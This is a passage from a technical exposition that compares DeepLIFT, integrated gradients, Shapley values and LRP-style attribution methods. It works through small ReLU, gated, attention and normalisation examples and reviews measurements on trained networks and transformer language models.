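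The hooks store only one set of values for each module, PyTorch's name for a building block of a network. If a network uses the same ReLU module twice, Captum can stop with an error, and the user then has to define separate modules. The hooks also miss nonlinearities called as plain functions, such as an exponential in the middle of a formula, though the current version of Captum intercepts many of these calls. A missed nonlinearity keeps its ordinary slope, so the attributions may no longer add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Users can check for this with the "convergence delta", which measures how far the sum of the attributions is from the correct total.

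### What the framework assumes

The framework applies to networks that alternate between weighted sums and nonlinearities that each take a single input. It does not cover multiplicative units, because a product of two units has no single slope to replace.

Max pooling has several inputs, and each implementation needs a rule for it. Suppose a pooling unit receives $(3, 0)$ in the baseline run and $(1, 2)$ in the input run, so that its output falls from 3 to 2. Ancona and colleagues keep the ordinary gradient, as the public DeepLIFT code did in 2017. This gradient is 1 for the second value, which is the larger in the input run, and 0 for the first. Multiplying it by the changes in the two values, $(-2, 2)$, gives $(0, 2)$, although the output fell by 1. Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) assign the whole change in output to the larger value in the input run, which gives $(0, -1)$. The total is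 right, but the negative attribution goes to the value that rose. Captum takes the maximum of both runs into account and gives $(-1, 0)$, which assigns the negative attribution to the value that fell. Whether DeepLIFT is complete on a network with max pooling therefore depends on the implementation.

A softmax also has several inputs, but Captum divides the change in each probability by the change in the logit of the same class. Suppose the logits of two classes go from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, -3)$. The first class's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.982, and Captum assigns the entire increase to the first logit. Yet changing only the second logit would have raised the probability to 0.953, while changing only the first would have raised it to 0.731. Explaining the logit instead of the probability avoids this problem.

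Some other methods change the backward pass in ways that no function $g(z)$ can express. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) discusses a broader family of modified backpropagation methods, including Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through each ReLU. Its factor depends on the incoming gradient as well as on $z$, so the backward pass is no longer linear and cannot be written as a sum over paths. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule does not fit either, because it needs two multipliers at each unit and the framework allows only one.

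## Two layers with biases, where DeepLIFT and integrated gradients part

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree on any single unit. They also agree on any network with one hidden layer and a linear output,

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\, A(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

whatever its biases and baseline. With both methods, the attributions for such a sum are the sums of the attributions for its terms, and each term is a single unit. The two methods can therefore differ only when one nonlinearity feeds into another. A ReLU network with a zero baseline also needs a bias somewhere, since otherwise every slope is constant along the path.

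### A worked example

A small network that meets both conditions is

$$F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\big)$$

Let the input be $(2, 2)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the outputs of the two inner ReLUs, and let $z = h_1 + h_2 - 1$ be the weighted sum that enters the outer ReLU.

| Quantity | At the baseline | At the input |
|---|---|---|
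| $x_1 - 1$ | $-1$ | 1 |
| $h_1$ | 0 | 1 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 2 |
| $z$ | $-1$ | 2 |
| $F$ | 0 | 2 |

All three ReLUs are active at the input, so both derivatives are 1 and gradient times input gives attributions of $(2, 2)$. They sum to 4, twice the change in output.

For DeepLIFT, the ratio at the first inner ReLU is $\tfrac12$, because its weighted sum rises by 2 and its output by 1. The ratio at the other inner ReLU is 1. At the outer ReLU, $z$ rises by 3 and the output by 2, so the ratio is $\tfrac23$. The attributions are $2 \times \tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac23$ for $x_1$ and $2 \times 1 \times \tfrac23 = \tfrac43$ for $x_2$.

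On the integrated gradients path, both features equal $2\alpha$. When $\alpha < \tfrac12$, the first inner ReLU is off and $z = 2\alpha - 1$ is negative, so the outer ReLU is off too. When $\alpha > \tfrac12$, all three ReLUs are on. Both derivatives are therefore 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so the attributions are $(1, 1)$.

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can switch from baseline to input. The output is 0 at $(2, 0)$ and 1 at $(0, 2)$. If $x_1$ switches first, it adds 0 and $x_2$ then adds 2. If $x_2$ switches first, each feature adds 1. The Shapley values are therefore $(\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$.

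Gradient times input departs from DeepLIFT at two of the ReLUs, where it uses a slope of 1 in place of $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac23$. The other three methods all agree about the hidden layer. Each hidden unit depends on one feature, so $x_1$ accounts for the entire rise of 1 in $h_1$ and $x_2$ for the entire rise of 2 in $h_2$. These methods part at the outer ReLU, where they divide the output of 2 differently:

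- DeepLIFT divides it in proportion to the two rises, 1 to 2.
- Integrated gradients counts only the part of each rise that happens while the outer ReLU is on. That part is 1 for both hidden units, because $h_2$ makes the first half of its rise while the outer ReLU is still off.
- The Shapley value depends on what each hidden unit does alone. The rise in $h_1$ only brings $z$ up to the threshold, while the rise in $h_2$ takes it past the threshold and produces an output of 1.

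### Averages of products and products of averages

Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as an approximation to integrated gradients that replaces the gradient at each nonlinearity with its average. To see what this approximation leaves out, let $s_j(\alpha)$ be the slope of hidden unit $j$ at a point on the path and $t(\alpha)$ the slope of the outer unit. The derivative contains the product $s_j t$, so integrated gradients needs the average of this product. For any two quantities,

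$$\text{average of } s_j t = (\text{average of } s_j)(\text{average of } t) + \mathrm{Cov}(s_j, t)$$

The covariance is positive if the two slopes tend to be large at the same points. In the example, $s_1$ and $t$ are both 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second. Each averages $\tfrac12$, so the product of the averages is $\tfrac14$. The average of the product is $\tfrac12$, so the covariance is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac14$.

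Covariance cannot explain the gap for $x_2$, because the slope of its inner ReLU is 1 along the entire path. DeepLIFT gives $x_2$ a third more than integrated gradients does because DeepLIFT's ratio at the outer unit is $\tfrac23$ instead of $\tfrac12$. The ratio averages the unit's slope over equal steps of $z$, and $z$ rises by 1 on the first half of the path and by 2 on the second, so the second half counts double.

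The uneven rise of $z$ also comes from the changing slopes of the hidden units, so one formula covers both effects. Let $v_j$ be the weight from hidden unit $j$ to the outer unit, $\Delta h_j$ and $\Delta z$ the changes from the baseline, and

$$c_j = v_j\, \big(w_j \cdot (x - x')\big)\, \mathrm{Cov}(s_j, t)$$

If $\Delta z$ is not zero, the attribution that passes through hidden unit $j$ under integrated gradients exceeds the one under DeepLIFT by

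$$c_j - \frac{v_j\, \Delta h_j}{\Delta z} \sum_k c_k$$

Integrated gradients leaves each covariance term with the hidden unit that produced it. DeepLIFT adds these terms up and divides the total among the units in proportion to each unit's contribution to the change in $z$. In the example, $c_1 = 2 \times \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$ and $c_2 = 0$. DeepLIFT assigns one third of this $\tfrac12$ to $h_1$ and two thirds to $h_2$, so $x_1$ gets $\tfrac13$ less and $x_2$ gets $\tfrac13$ more than under integrated gradients.

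The two methods therefore agree if either the outer slope or every hidden slope is constant along the path. They also agree if there is only one hidden unit, because the pool then goes back to the unit it came from. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1) - 1)$ at $x = 4$, both slopes change along the path from zero, but DeepLIFT's ratios of $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac23$ still multiply to the average derivative, $\tfrac12$.

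The covariance can also be negative. Consider

$$G(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) - 1\big)$$

at the same input and baseline. The output rises from 0 to 1. Raising $x_1$ switches off a unit that holds the output down, but this is complete at $\alpha = \tfrac12$, exactly when the outer ReLU turns on. The two slopes are never nonzero together, so integrated gradients gives $(0, 1)$. DeepLIFT gives $(\tfrac13, \tfrac23)$ and the Shapley value $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$.

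Without the change in $x_1$, the input would be $(0, 2)$ and the output would be 0, so an attribution of zero for $x_1$ is hard to defend. We therefore can't assume that DeepLIFT is wrong whenever it differs from integrated gradients.

### DeepLIFT as integrated gradients layer by layer

By the theorem of Deng and colleagues, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is integrated gradients applied layer by layer.

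In a network with several layers, DeepLIFT amounts to applying integrated gradients one layer at a time, from the top down. The first step treats the units of the last hidden layer as input features, with their values from the baseline run as the baseline, and applies integrated gradients to the output unit. Each hidden unit's attribution is then divided among the units below it in the proportions that integrated gradients gives for that hidden unit alone, and this continues down to the inputs.

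The layer-by-layer procedure differs from ordinary integrated gradients in the path it takes through the hidden layers. In the first example, the hidden values $(h_1, h_2)$ go from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$, and the procedure follows the straight line between these points. At a fraction $\tau$ of the way, $z = 3\tau - 1$, so the outer ReLU is on for the last two thirds of the line and the hidden units receive attributions of $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac43$.

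When the inputs move in a straight line, however, the hidden values follow a bent path. They go from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ while the outer ReLU is off, then to $(1, 2)$ while it is on. Each hidden unit rises by 1 on the second leg, which gives contributions of $(1, 1)$. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients use the same endpoints in every layer, but DeepLIFT replaces the path between them with a straight line in each layer. If a layer has more units than the network has inputs, that line can pass through combinations of hidden values that no input would produce.

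Deng, Zou and colleagues (2020) judged DeepLIFT more harshly in an earlier paper by the same group, *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods*. They expanded a unit's output in powers of its inputs' changes and showed that DeepLIFT gives each input its own first-order term, plus a share of all the higher-order terms in proportion to its weighted change. They criticised DeepLIFT for not distinguishing the higher-order contributions of different inputs, and credited integrated gradients with assigning them correctly.

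On a single unit, these two assignments are identical. Let $u_i = w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. The second-order part of the change in output is $\tfrac12 \sigma'' (\sum_j u_j)^2$, with the second derivative taken at the baseline. DeepLIFT gives input $i$ the fraction $u_i / \sum_j u_j$ of this, or $\tfrac12 \sigma'' u_i \sum_j u_j$. Integrated gradients gives it all of its own term, $\tfrac12 \sigma'' u_i^2$, and half of each cross term $\sigma'' u_i u_j$, which adds up to the same amount. So if the criticism applies to DeepLIFT within a layer, it also applies to integrated gradients. The methods differ only because of how DeepLIFT combines layers.

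In the 2020 paper, Deng and colleagues also suggest that working layer by layer may limit the problem, because higher-order terms are much smaller within one layer than across a network. Their measurements support this only weakly, since the terms beyond second order were not much smaller within layers. They compared actual attributions with second-order formulas on two three-layer sigmoid networks for handwritten digits, and measured the squared error relative to the squared size of the attributions. For DeepLIFT, averaged over single layers, the error was 2.35 per cent on the fully connected network and 32.76 per cent on the convolutional one. For integrated gradients, across the whole network, it was 3.50 and 40.29 per cent.

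### Two networks for one function

Because DeepLIFT straightens the path separately in each layer, its attributions depend on what the layers are. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with the pair

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - 1\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

(Their appendix misprints the second network as a copy of the first, but it defines the inner expression for $g$ as above.) If $x_1$ is at least 1, then $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$, so the two networks give the same output. If $x_1$ is less than 1, both give 0.

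Between the zero baseline and the input $(3, 1)$, the output rises from 0 to 1. In $f$, both inner ratios are 1. The outer weighted sum goes from $-1$ to 1, so the outer ratio is $\tfrac12$. In $g$, the first inner unit goes from 0 to 2 while $x_1$ rises by 3, so its ratio is $\tfrac23$, and the outer ratio is 1.

| Method | Attributions on $f$ | Attributions on $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $(3, -1)$ | $(3, -1)$ |
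| Integrated gradients | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(1.5, -0.5)$ |
| DeepLIFT | $(1.5, -0.5)$ | $(2, -1)$ |

DeepLIFT matches integrated gradients on $f$ because only the outer slope changes along the path. On $g$, the first inner unit turns on at $\alpha = \tfrac13$ and the outer one at $\alpha = \tfrac12$, so their slopes vary together. The Shapley value also happens to be $(1.5, -0.5)$, but it differs from integrated gradients at $(4, 1)$.

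The two networks have the same architecture and the same weights. They differ only in whether the bias of $-1$ sits in the outer layer or the inner one. One can also split it. For any $c$ between 0 and 1, the network

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - c) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - (1 - c)\big)$$

computes the same function, and DeepLIFT gives

$$\left( \frac{3 - c}{2 - c},\; \frac{-1}{2 - c} \right)$$

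As $c$ goes from 0 to 1, the attribution to $x_1$ takes every value from 1.5 to 2, although the function stays the same. Sundararajan and colleagues note that training could reach any of several equivalent sets of parameters, depending for instance on the random starting values. Two such networks would make the same predictions on every input, so no test of their outputs could explain why their DeepLIFT attributions differ.

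### Inputs close to the baseline

Sarpong and Commey claim in their survey that DeepLIFT and integrated gradients coincide "in the small-input-increment limit". If this means that the input approaches the baseline, the claim is true but not very informative about these two methods in particular.

On a smooth network, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and the Shapley value all equal gradient times difference to first order. Each multiplies the feature's change from the baseline by the output's partial derivative with respect to that feature, evaluated at the baseline.

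DeepLIFT and integrated gradients stay together one order longer. Over a short path, each slope changes by an amount proportional to the distance, so the covariance of two slopes shrinks with the square of the distance. The attribution has another factor of the distance in front, so the gap shrinks with the cube. For example, take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \big((1 + x_1)^2 + x_2\big)^2$$

where squaring is the nonlinearity in both layers and $x_2$ goes directly to the outer one. At the input $(d, d)$ with a zero baseline, the attributions to $x_1$ are

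$$\text{integrated gradients: } 4d + 8d^2 + \tfrac{16}{3} d^3 + d^4, \qquad \text{DeepLIFT: } 4d + 8d^2 + 5d^3 + d^4$$

The gap is $d^3/3$, so halving the distance $d$ divides the gap by eight. Gradient times difference is already wrong in the second-order term, which it gives as $16d^2$ instead of $8d^2$.

On ReLU networks, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree exactly once the input is close enough to the baseline, because no unit then changes sign between the baseline and the input, so every slope is constant along the path. But this agreement can be trivial. In the first worked example, if we replace the input $(2, 2)$ with $(d, d)$ for any positive $d$ below 1, the output stays at zero and both methods return $(0, 0)$. We couldn't predict from this that DeepLIFT will assign $x_2$ twice as much as $x_1$ at $(2, 2)$ while integrated gradients assigns them equal amounts.

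Real inputs are usually far outside the region where the slopes are constant. Inside that region, gradient times input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline, but Hesse and colleagues found large differences between the two on the ImageNet classifiers with biases that they tested.

Sarpong and Commey also place unnecessary conditions on the limit by requiring monotone nonlinearities and ruling out skip connections and concatenation. A ratio of small changes approaches the slope whether or not the function is monotone, and adding or concatenating values is a linear step, through which DeepLIFT passes contributions back exactly.

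The claim about "small input increments" would be more useful if the phrase referred to steps along the path. We can split the line from $x'$ to $x$ into short pieces, apply DeepLIFT to each piece with its start as the baseline, and add up the results. On a smooth network, the sum approaches integrated gradients as the pieces shrink, even if $x$ is far from $x'$. In the first example, two pieces are enough. From $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, DeepLIFT gives $(0, 0)$, and from $(1, 1)$ to $(2, 2)$ it gives $(1, 1)$. Their sum equals the integrated gradients result.

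Splitting the path at its midpoint is also a quick check for anyone who uses DeepLIFT as a substitute for integrated gradients. If the attributions change noticeably, DeepLIFT in one step was not a close approximation. It may still be a poor one if they barely change, because two steps can miss the same nonlinearities as one.

### Measurements on trained networks

The size of the gap on a trained network has to be measured experimentally. Ancona and colleagues measured how closely each method satisfied Sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of any $n$ features to sum to the drop in output when those features are removed. They did not compare the two methods' attributions feature by feature.

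For each input and each $n$, they removed 100 random sets of $n$ features and computed the Pearson correlation between the changes in output and the summed attributions. They varied $n$ from one to about 80 per cent of all features, and averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs from each dataset.

| Data | Networks |
|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | a fully connected network with two hidden layers and a convolutional network, each with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus |
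| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | a convolutional network with ReLUs |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | a network with one hidden layer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network |

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT matched closely on all of these networks except the LSTM, and most closely on the simple ones. Occlusion measures the effect of removing single features, so as expected it did best for very small sets of features, but its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. For larger sets, the paper recommends integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP. On Inception V3, all the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting whether a feature raised or lowered the output, so their agreement there does not mean that they were right.

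On the film reviews, all the methods agreed on the network with one hidden layer, with correlations at or near the maximum for almost every $n$. Gradient times input and occlusion agreed with the others because the network is nearly linear. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree with each other on any network with one hidden layer if the explained output is the raw score, so their agreement here is not evidence that they stay close in deeper networks. The MNIST networks are a test of that because they have at least two layers of nonlinearities before the output.

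The measure also misses some differences between attributions. Multiplying all the attributions by the same positive number does not change a Pearson correlation. Neither does adding the same number to every attribution, since all the sets in one measurement have the same size. In the first worked example, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 1 and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 2. DeepLIFT's $(\tfrac23, \tfrac43)$ and the Shapley value's $(\tfrac12, \tfrac32)$ differ, but both correlate perfectly with these drops. Such coincidences are much less likely with many features, but two methods with nearly identical curves can still differ in scale.

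These measurements date from 2018, and none of the networks was a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. They make it plausible that the two methods differ little on modest convolutional and fully connected networks, but they cannot establish how close the methods are on current models. A broader comparison by Krishna and colleagues gives some reason for caution. According to Sarpong and Commey, it tested six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. That figure covers many pairs of methods, so it does not show how much DeepLIFT and integrated gradients differed.

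## Products, gates and attention

The modified chain rule does not cover networks that multiply one hidden unit by another. Recurrent networks do this in their gates, and transformers do it in every attention layer. Where networks multiply units this way, both DeepLIFT and gradient times input can count the same change in output twice.

### Why a product counts twice

Ancona and colleagues show the problem with the function

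$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

Between a baseline of zero and the input $(3, 2)$, both ReLUs rise from 0 to 2, so the output rises from 0 to 4.

DeepLIFT has no ratio for the product, so the backward pass uses the ordinary derivative. The derivative with respect to each factor is the value of the other factor, and both factors equal 2. At the first ReLU, the weighted sum goes from $-1$ to 2 while the ReLU's output rises by 2, so DeepLIFT's ratio is $\tfrac23$. At the second ReLU, the ratio is 1. The attributions are $3 \times \tfrac23 \times 2 = 4$ for $x_1$ and $2 \times 1 \times 2 = 4$ for $x_2$. They add up to 8, which is twice the change in the network's output.

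| Method | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $(6, 4)$ | 10 |
| DeepLIFT | $(4, 4)$ | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | $(\tfrac83, \tfrac43)$ | 4 |
| Discrete Shapley value | $(2, 2)$ | 4 |

To see where the excess comes from, let the factors $a$ and $b$ change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta b$ from the baseline. Multiplying each change by the other factor's value at the input gives a total of

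$$b\,\Delta a + a\,\Delta b = \Delta(ab) + \Delta a\,\Delta b$$

The term $\Delta a\,\Delta b$ is the part of the output change that arises only when both factors change. Each factor's attribution includes all of it, so the total includes it twice. If both factors are zero at the baseline, this term is the whole product, and the attributions sum to twice the product.

The Shapley value divides the 4 equally because neither feature can raise the output alone. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ the larger share because the first ReLU turns on only a third of the way along the path. By then the second ReLU has already reached $\tfrac23$, so the first ReLU's entire increase is multiplied by at least that much.

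### Two ways to repair the rule

One repair treats the product as a game with two players and gives each factor its Shapley value:

$$\Delta a \cdot \frac{b + b'}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta b \cdot \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

where $a'$ and $b'$ are the values at the baseline. These add up to $\Delta(ab)$ exactly. They are also what integrated gradients gives for the product alone, because the average of $b$ along a straight line is $(b + b')/2$. If both factors start at zero, each gets half of the product, and DeepLIFT's attributions in the example become $(2, 2)$. Equal halves would be wrong for other baselines. If $a$ stays at 5 while $b$ rises from 1 to 3, the formula correctly gives the whole change of 10 to $b$.

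The other repair treats one factor as a constant and gives the entire product to the other. This suits a gate, which is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of a signal gets through. A simple gated signal is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \sigma(x_1)\, x_2$$

At $(2, 1)$ the gate is at 0.881, and so is the output. With a zero baseline, the methods give:

| Method | $x_1$ (gate) | $x_2$ (signal) | Sum |
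|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.210 | 0.881 | 1.091 |
| DeepLIFT with the ordinary derivative at the product | 0.381 | 0.881 | 1.262 |
| DeepLIFT with the Shapley rule at the product | 0.190 | 0.690 | 0.881 |
| Discrete Shapley value | 0.190 | 0.690 | 0.881 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.164 | 0.717 | 0.881 |
| Gate held constant | 0 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Holding the gate constant gives the correct total here because the signal is zero at the baseline. But it gives $x_1$ no credit, even though setting $x_1$ to zero would lower the output from 0.881 to 0.5.

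Both repairs take one line of code in PyTorch, where `detach()` keeps a number but stops the gradient from passing through it:

```
equal halves:   0.5 * a * b + 0.5 * (a * b).detach()
constant gate:  signal * gate.detach()
```

Neither line changes the output of the forward pass. The first halves the gradient, which corrects the doubling for a product of degree 2.

An LSTM multiplies by several gates for every word it reads. The "forget" gate sets how much of the network's memory to keep, another gate sets how much new information to add, and a third sets how much of the memory to pass on. Information from the start of a review goes through the forget gate once for each later word, so errors from these multiplications can accumulate. Ancona and colleagues say multiplication caused DeepLIFT to diverge from integrated gradients on their film-review LSTM, where DeepLIFT's attributions were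 not meaningful. They advise against using this form of DeepLIFT on networks with multiplicative interactions.

They also report that LRP gave interesting results on LSTMs after other researchers adjusted its rule for products, but object that such changes make it harder to write the method as a modified chain rule. This objection is much weaker now, because implementing the changes with automatic differentiation takes only the `detach()` lines above.

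### Three factors and the order of multiplication

Splitting each product equally between its two factors makes the attributions depend on how the network groups its multiplications. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with $x_1 x_2 x_3$ at $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, the last multiplication gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the pair, which then splits its share into 6 and 6. If it computes $x_1 (x_2 x_3)$, $x_1$ gets 12 and the others get 6 each. With either grouping, Shapley values and integrated gradients computed on the whole product both give 8 to each factor. Computing a Shapley value at every multiplication therefore does not give the Shapley value of the network.

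The same ambiguity occurs in linear attention, a simplified form of attention that multiplies three matrices and can start with either the first two or the last two. You et al. built two linear attention networks for small images of handwritten digits, identical except for this order. The LRP scores from the two networks were not fully correlated.

### Attention

A transformer represents a text as one vector per token, a token being a word or part of a word. An attention head lets each token collect information from others. Leaving out a fixed weight matrix, its output at position $j$ is

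$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij}\, x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the attention weight, meaning the share of attention that position $j$ gives to token $i$. The weights come from a softmax over matching scores $q_{ij}$. Each score is itself a product of a "key" computed from token $i$ and a "query" computed from token $j$. Attention therefore multiplies twice, and every factor depends on the input. If there are only two tokens and one has a score and a vector of zero, the head reduces to the gated signal $\sigma(x_1)\,x_2$, with the other token's score as $x_1$.

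We can work out how much gradient times input overcounts by multiplying all the token vectors by a number $s$ and differentiating at $s = 1$. The vectors $x_i$ in the sum grow like $s$, but the scores grow like $s^2$, because they are products of keys and queries. The attributions that enter the head therefore sum to

$$\sum_j \big(y_j + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_j(q, x)\big) \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

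where $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between scores and token vectors under the attention weights of position $j$. The terms with $y_j$ alone are the correct total, so the covariance is the error. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive this equation and point out that the covariance is unlikely to be zero, because the scores are functions of the token vectors. They state it for centred scores and vectors, but the scaling argument does not need that assumption.

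### Normalisation layers

Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its size. Doubling the vector doubles the divisor, so the output doesn't change. The layer is therefore homogeneous of degree 0, apart from the effect of a small constant $\epsilon$ that prevents division by zero. By Euler's theorem, gradient times input through such a layer sums to zero, whatever the output.

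For layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, Ali and colleagues prove that the fraction of the total that survives is

$$\frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, this is one part in a million. Skip connections carry some of the total around the layer, so the attributions for a whole transformer do not have to sum to zero.

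Gradient times input is not the only method that has trouble with normalisation. For a simple case, take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2 + \epsilon}}$$

at $(3, 4)$ with a zero baseline and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. The output rises from 0 to 0.6.

| Method | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | $(0.384, -0.384)$ | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | $(3.75, -3.15)$ | 0.6 |
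| Discrete Shapley value | $(0.8, -0.2)$ | 0.6 |
| Divisor held constant | $(0.6, 0)$ | 0.6 |

The integrated gradients attributions add up to the correct total, but both are several times as large as the output. The slopes at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path are about $1/\alpha$ times those at the input, so the steep region near zero dominates the average. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the attributions grow without limit. In a trained transformer, the size of this effect depends on how close the vectors entering the normalisation layers get to zero along the path.

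### Holding attention and normalisation constant

Ali and colleagues fix both attention and normalization layers by treating the attention weights and the divisors as constants, then computing gradient times input. Each layer is then linear in the vectors that pass through it, which removes both the double counting and the collapse to zero. For attention, this is the same rule as holding a gate constant, which they trace to earlier work on LSTMs. Because the attention weights are held constant, queries and keys get no credit.

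The completeness tests used two transformers, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for handwritten digits. The repaired attributions summed to nearly the output score, with small errors that probably come from bias terms. The sums from ordinary gradient times input were much further from the score, and on the digits they were almost anticorrelated with it.

They also tested whether the attributions identified the important tokens. Starting from a sentence of placeholders, they restored the real tokens in order of attribution and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. A similar test on graphs added nodes to an empty graph. Averaged over nine datasets, treating only normalisation as constant raised the area by 0.049 compared with gradient times input. Treating only attention as constant raised it by 0.009 on average, but slightly lowered it on two datasets.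 Doing both raised it by 0.055, so most of the improvement came from treating normalisation as constant.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object to treating attention weights as constants, because this ignores how the model computes them. Their method assigns half of each product to the attention weight and half to the value it multiplies. They prove that dividing a product of $N$ factors equally among them gives their Shapley values with a zero baseline. They use the ordinary derivative for the softmax and pass relevance unchanged through normalisation layers and activation functions.

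On the gated signal $\sigma(x_1)\,x_2$ at $(2, 1)$, with the gate written as a two-token softmax, these rules give 0.105 to the score $x_1$ and 0.440 to the value $x_2$. Each is half of what gradient times input gives, and they sum to 0.545, while the signal's output is 0.881. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remainder to a hidden bias in the softmax, since a softmax returns nonzero weights even when all its scores are zero. Their method is therefore complete only if we count the bias as a recipient.

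You et al. compared holding attention constant with AttnLRP on BERT, an older language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews. They used leave-one-out, which is occlusion applied to tokens, as the standard. Holding attention constant correlated better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did, mainly because of the middle and late layers. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's rule for products could be more useful. AttnLRP also does better on tests that insert or delete many tokens in order of attribution.

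Leave-one-out scores are also an odd target for a complete method. For the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ above, removing any one factor lowers the output by 24, so the leave-one-out scores sum to 72. A method that divides 24 among the factors can match these scores only up to scale, and correlation ignores scale.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore positional encodings, which give the model each token's position, so these methods fail to satisfy completeness. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows how to compute AttnLRP as gradient times input with modified derivatives. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this faster form to score how strongly each input affects a transformer's forecasts.

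### Attribution patching

The same formulas can assign credit to units inside a network. To find out which parts of a language model produce some behaviour, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts, replace one component's activation in the first run with its activation from the second, and measure how the output changes. This is a direct intervention, but it takes a separate run for every component.

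Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2022 as a fast estimate of these effects. If $n$ is a component's activation and $L$ the output measure, the estimate is

$$\big(n_{\text{patch}} - n_{\text{original}}\big) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

with the derivative taken in the original run. This is gradient times difference with the patch run as the baseline. The sign is reversed because the estimate concerns a move from the original activation to the baseline. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all components at once.

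Attribution patching uses one slope, so it has the weaknesses of gradient times difference. A more accurate variant applies integrated gradients to the activation, averaging the slope at several points between the two runs. Samuel Marks and colleagues used this variant to find circuits, small groups of internal features that together produce a behaviour.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single backward pass but replaces the derivative with a coefficient from LRP. Its method, relevance patching, holds constant the divisors in normalisation layers and part of the activation function. GPT-2, for example, uses GELU, which multiplies $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Holding $\Phi(z)$ constant gives the factor $A(z)/z$ from epsilon-LRP, which is 0.16 at $z = -1$, while the true slope there is $-0.08$. For models whose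 layers multiply two streams of activations, relevance patching halves the gradient at the product. The experiments used no special rule for attention.

They compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts about two people. A typical prompt describes two people going somewhere and ends as one of them gives something "to", so the model has to name the other. The patch prompt swaps their roles. The table shows the correlation with activation patching, rounded to two decimals, first for attribution patching and then for relevance patching. MLP layers are the transformer's ordinary layers of weighted sums and nonlinearities, and the residual stream is the running total that each layer adds its output to.

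| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.55, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73, 0.90 | 0.98, 0.99 | 0.51, 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70, 0.87 | 0.88, 0.90 | 0.50, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68, 0.92 | 0.93, 0.97 | 0.72, 0.98 |
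| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |

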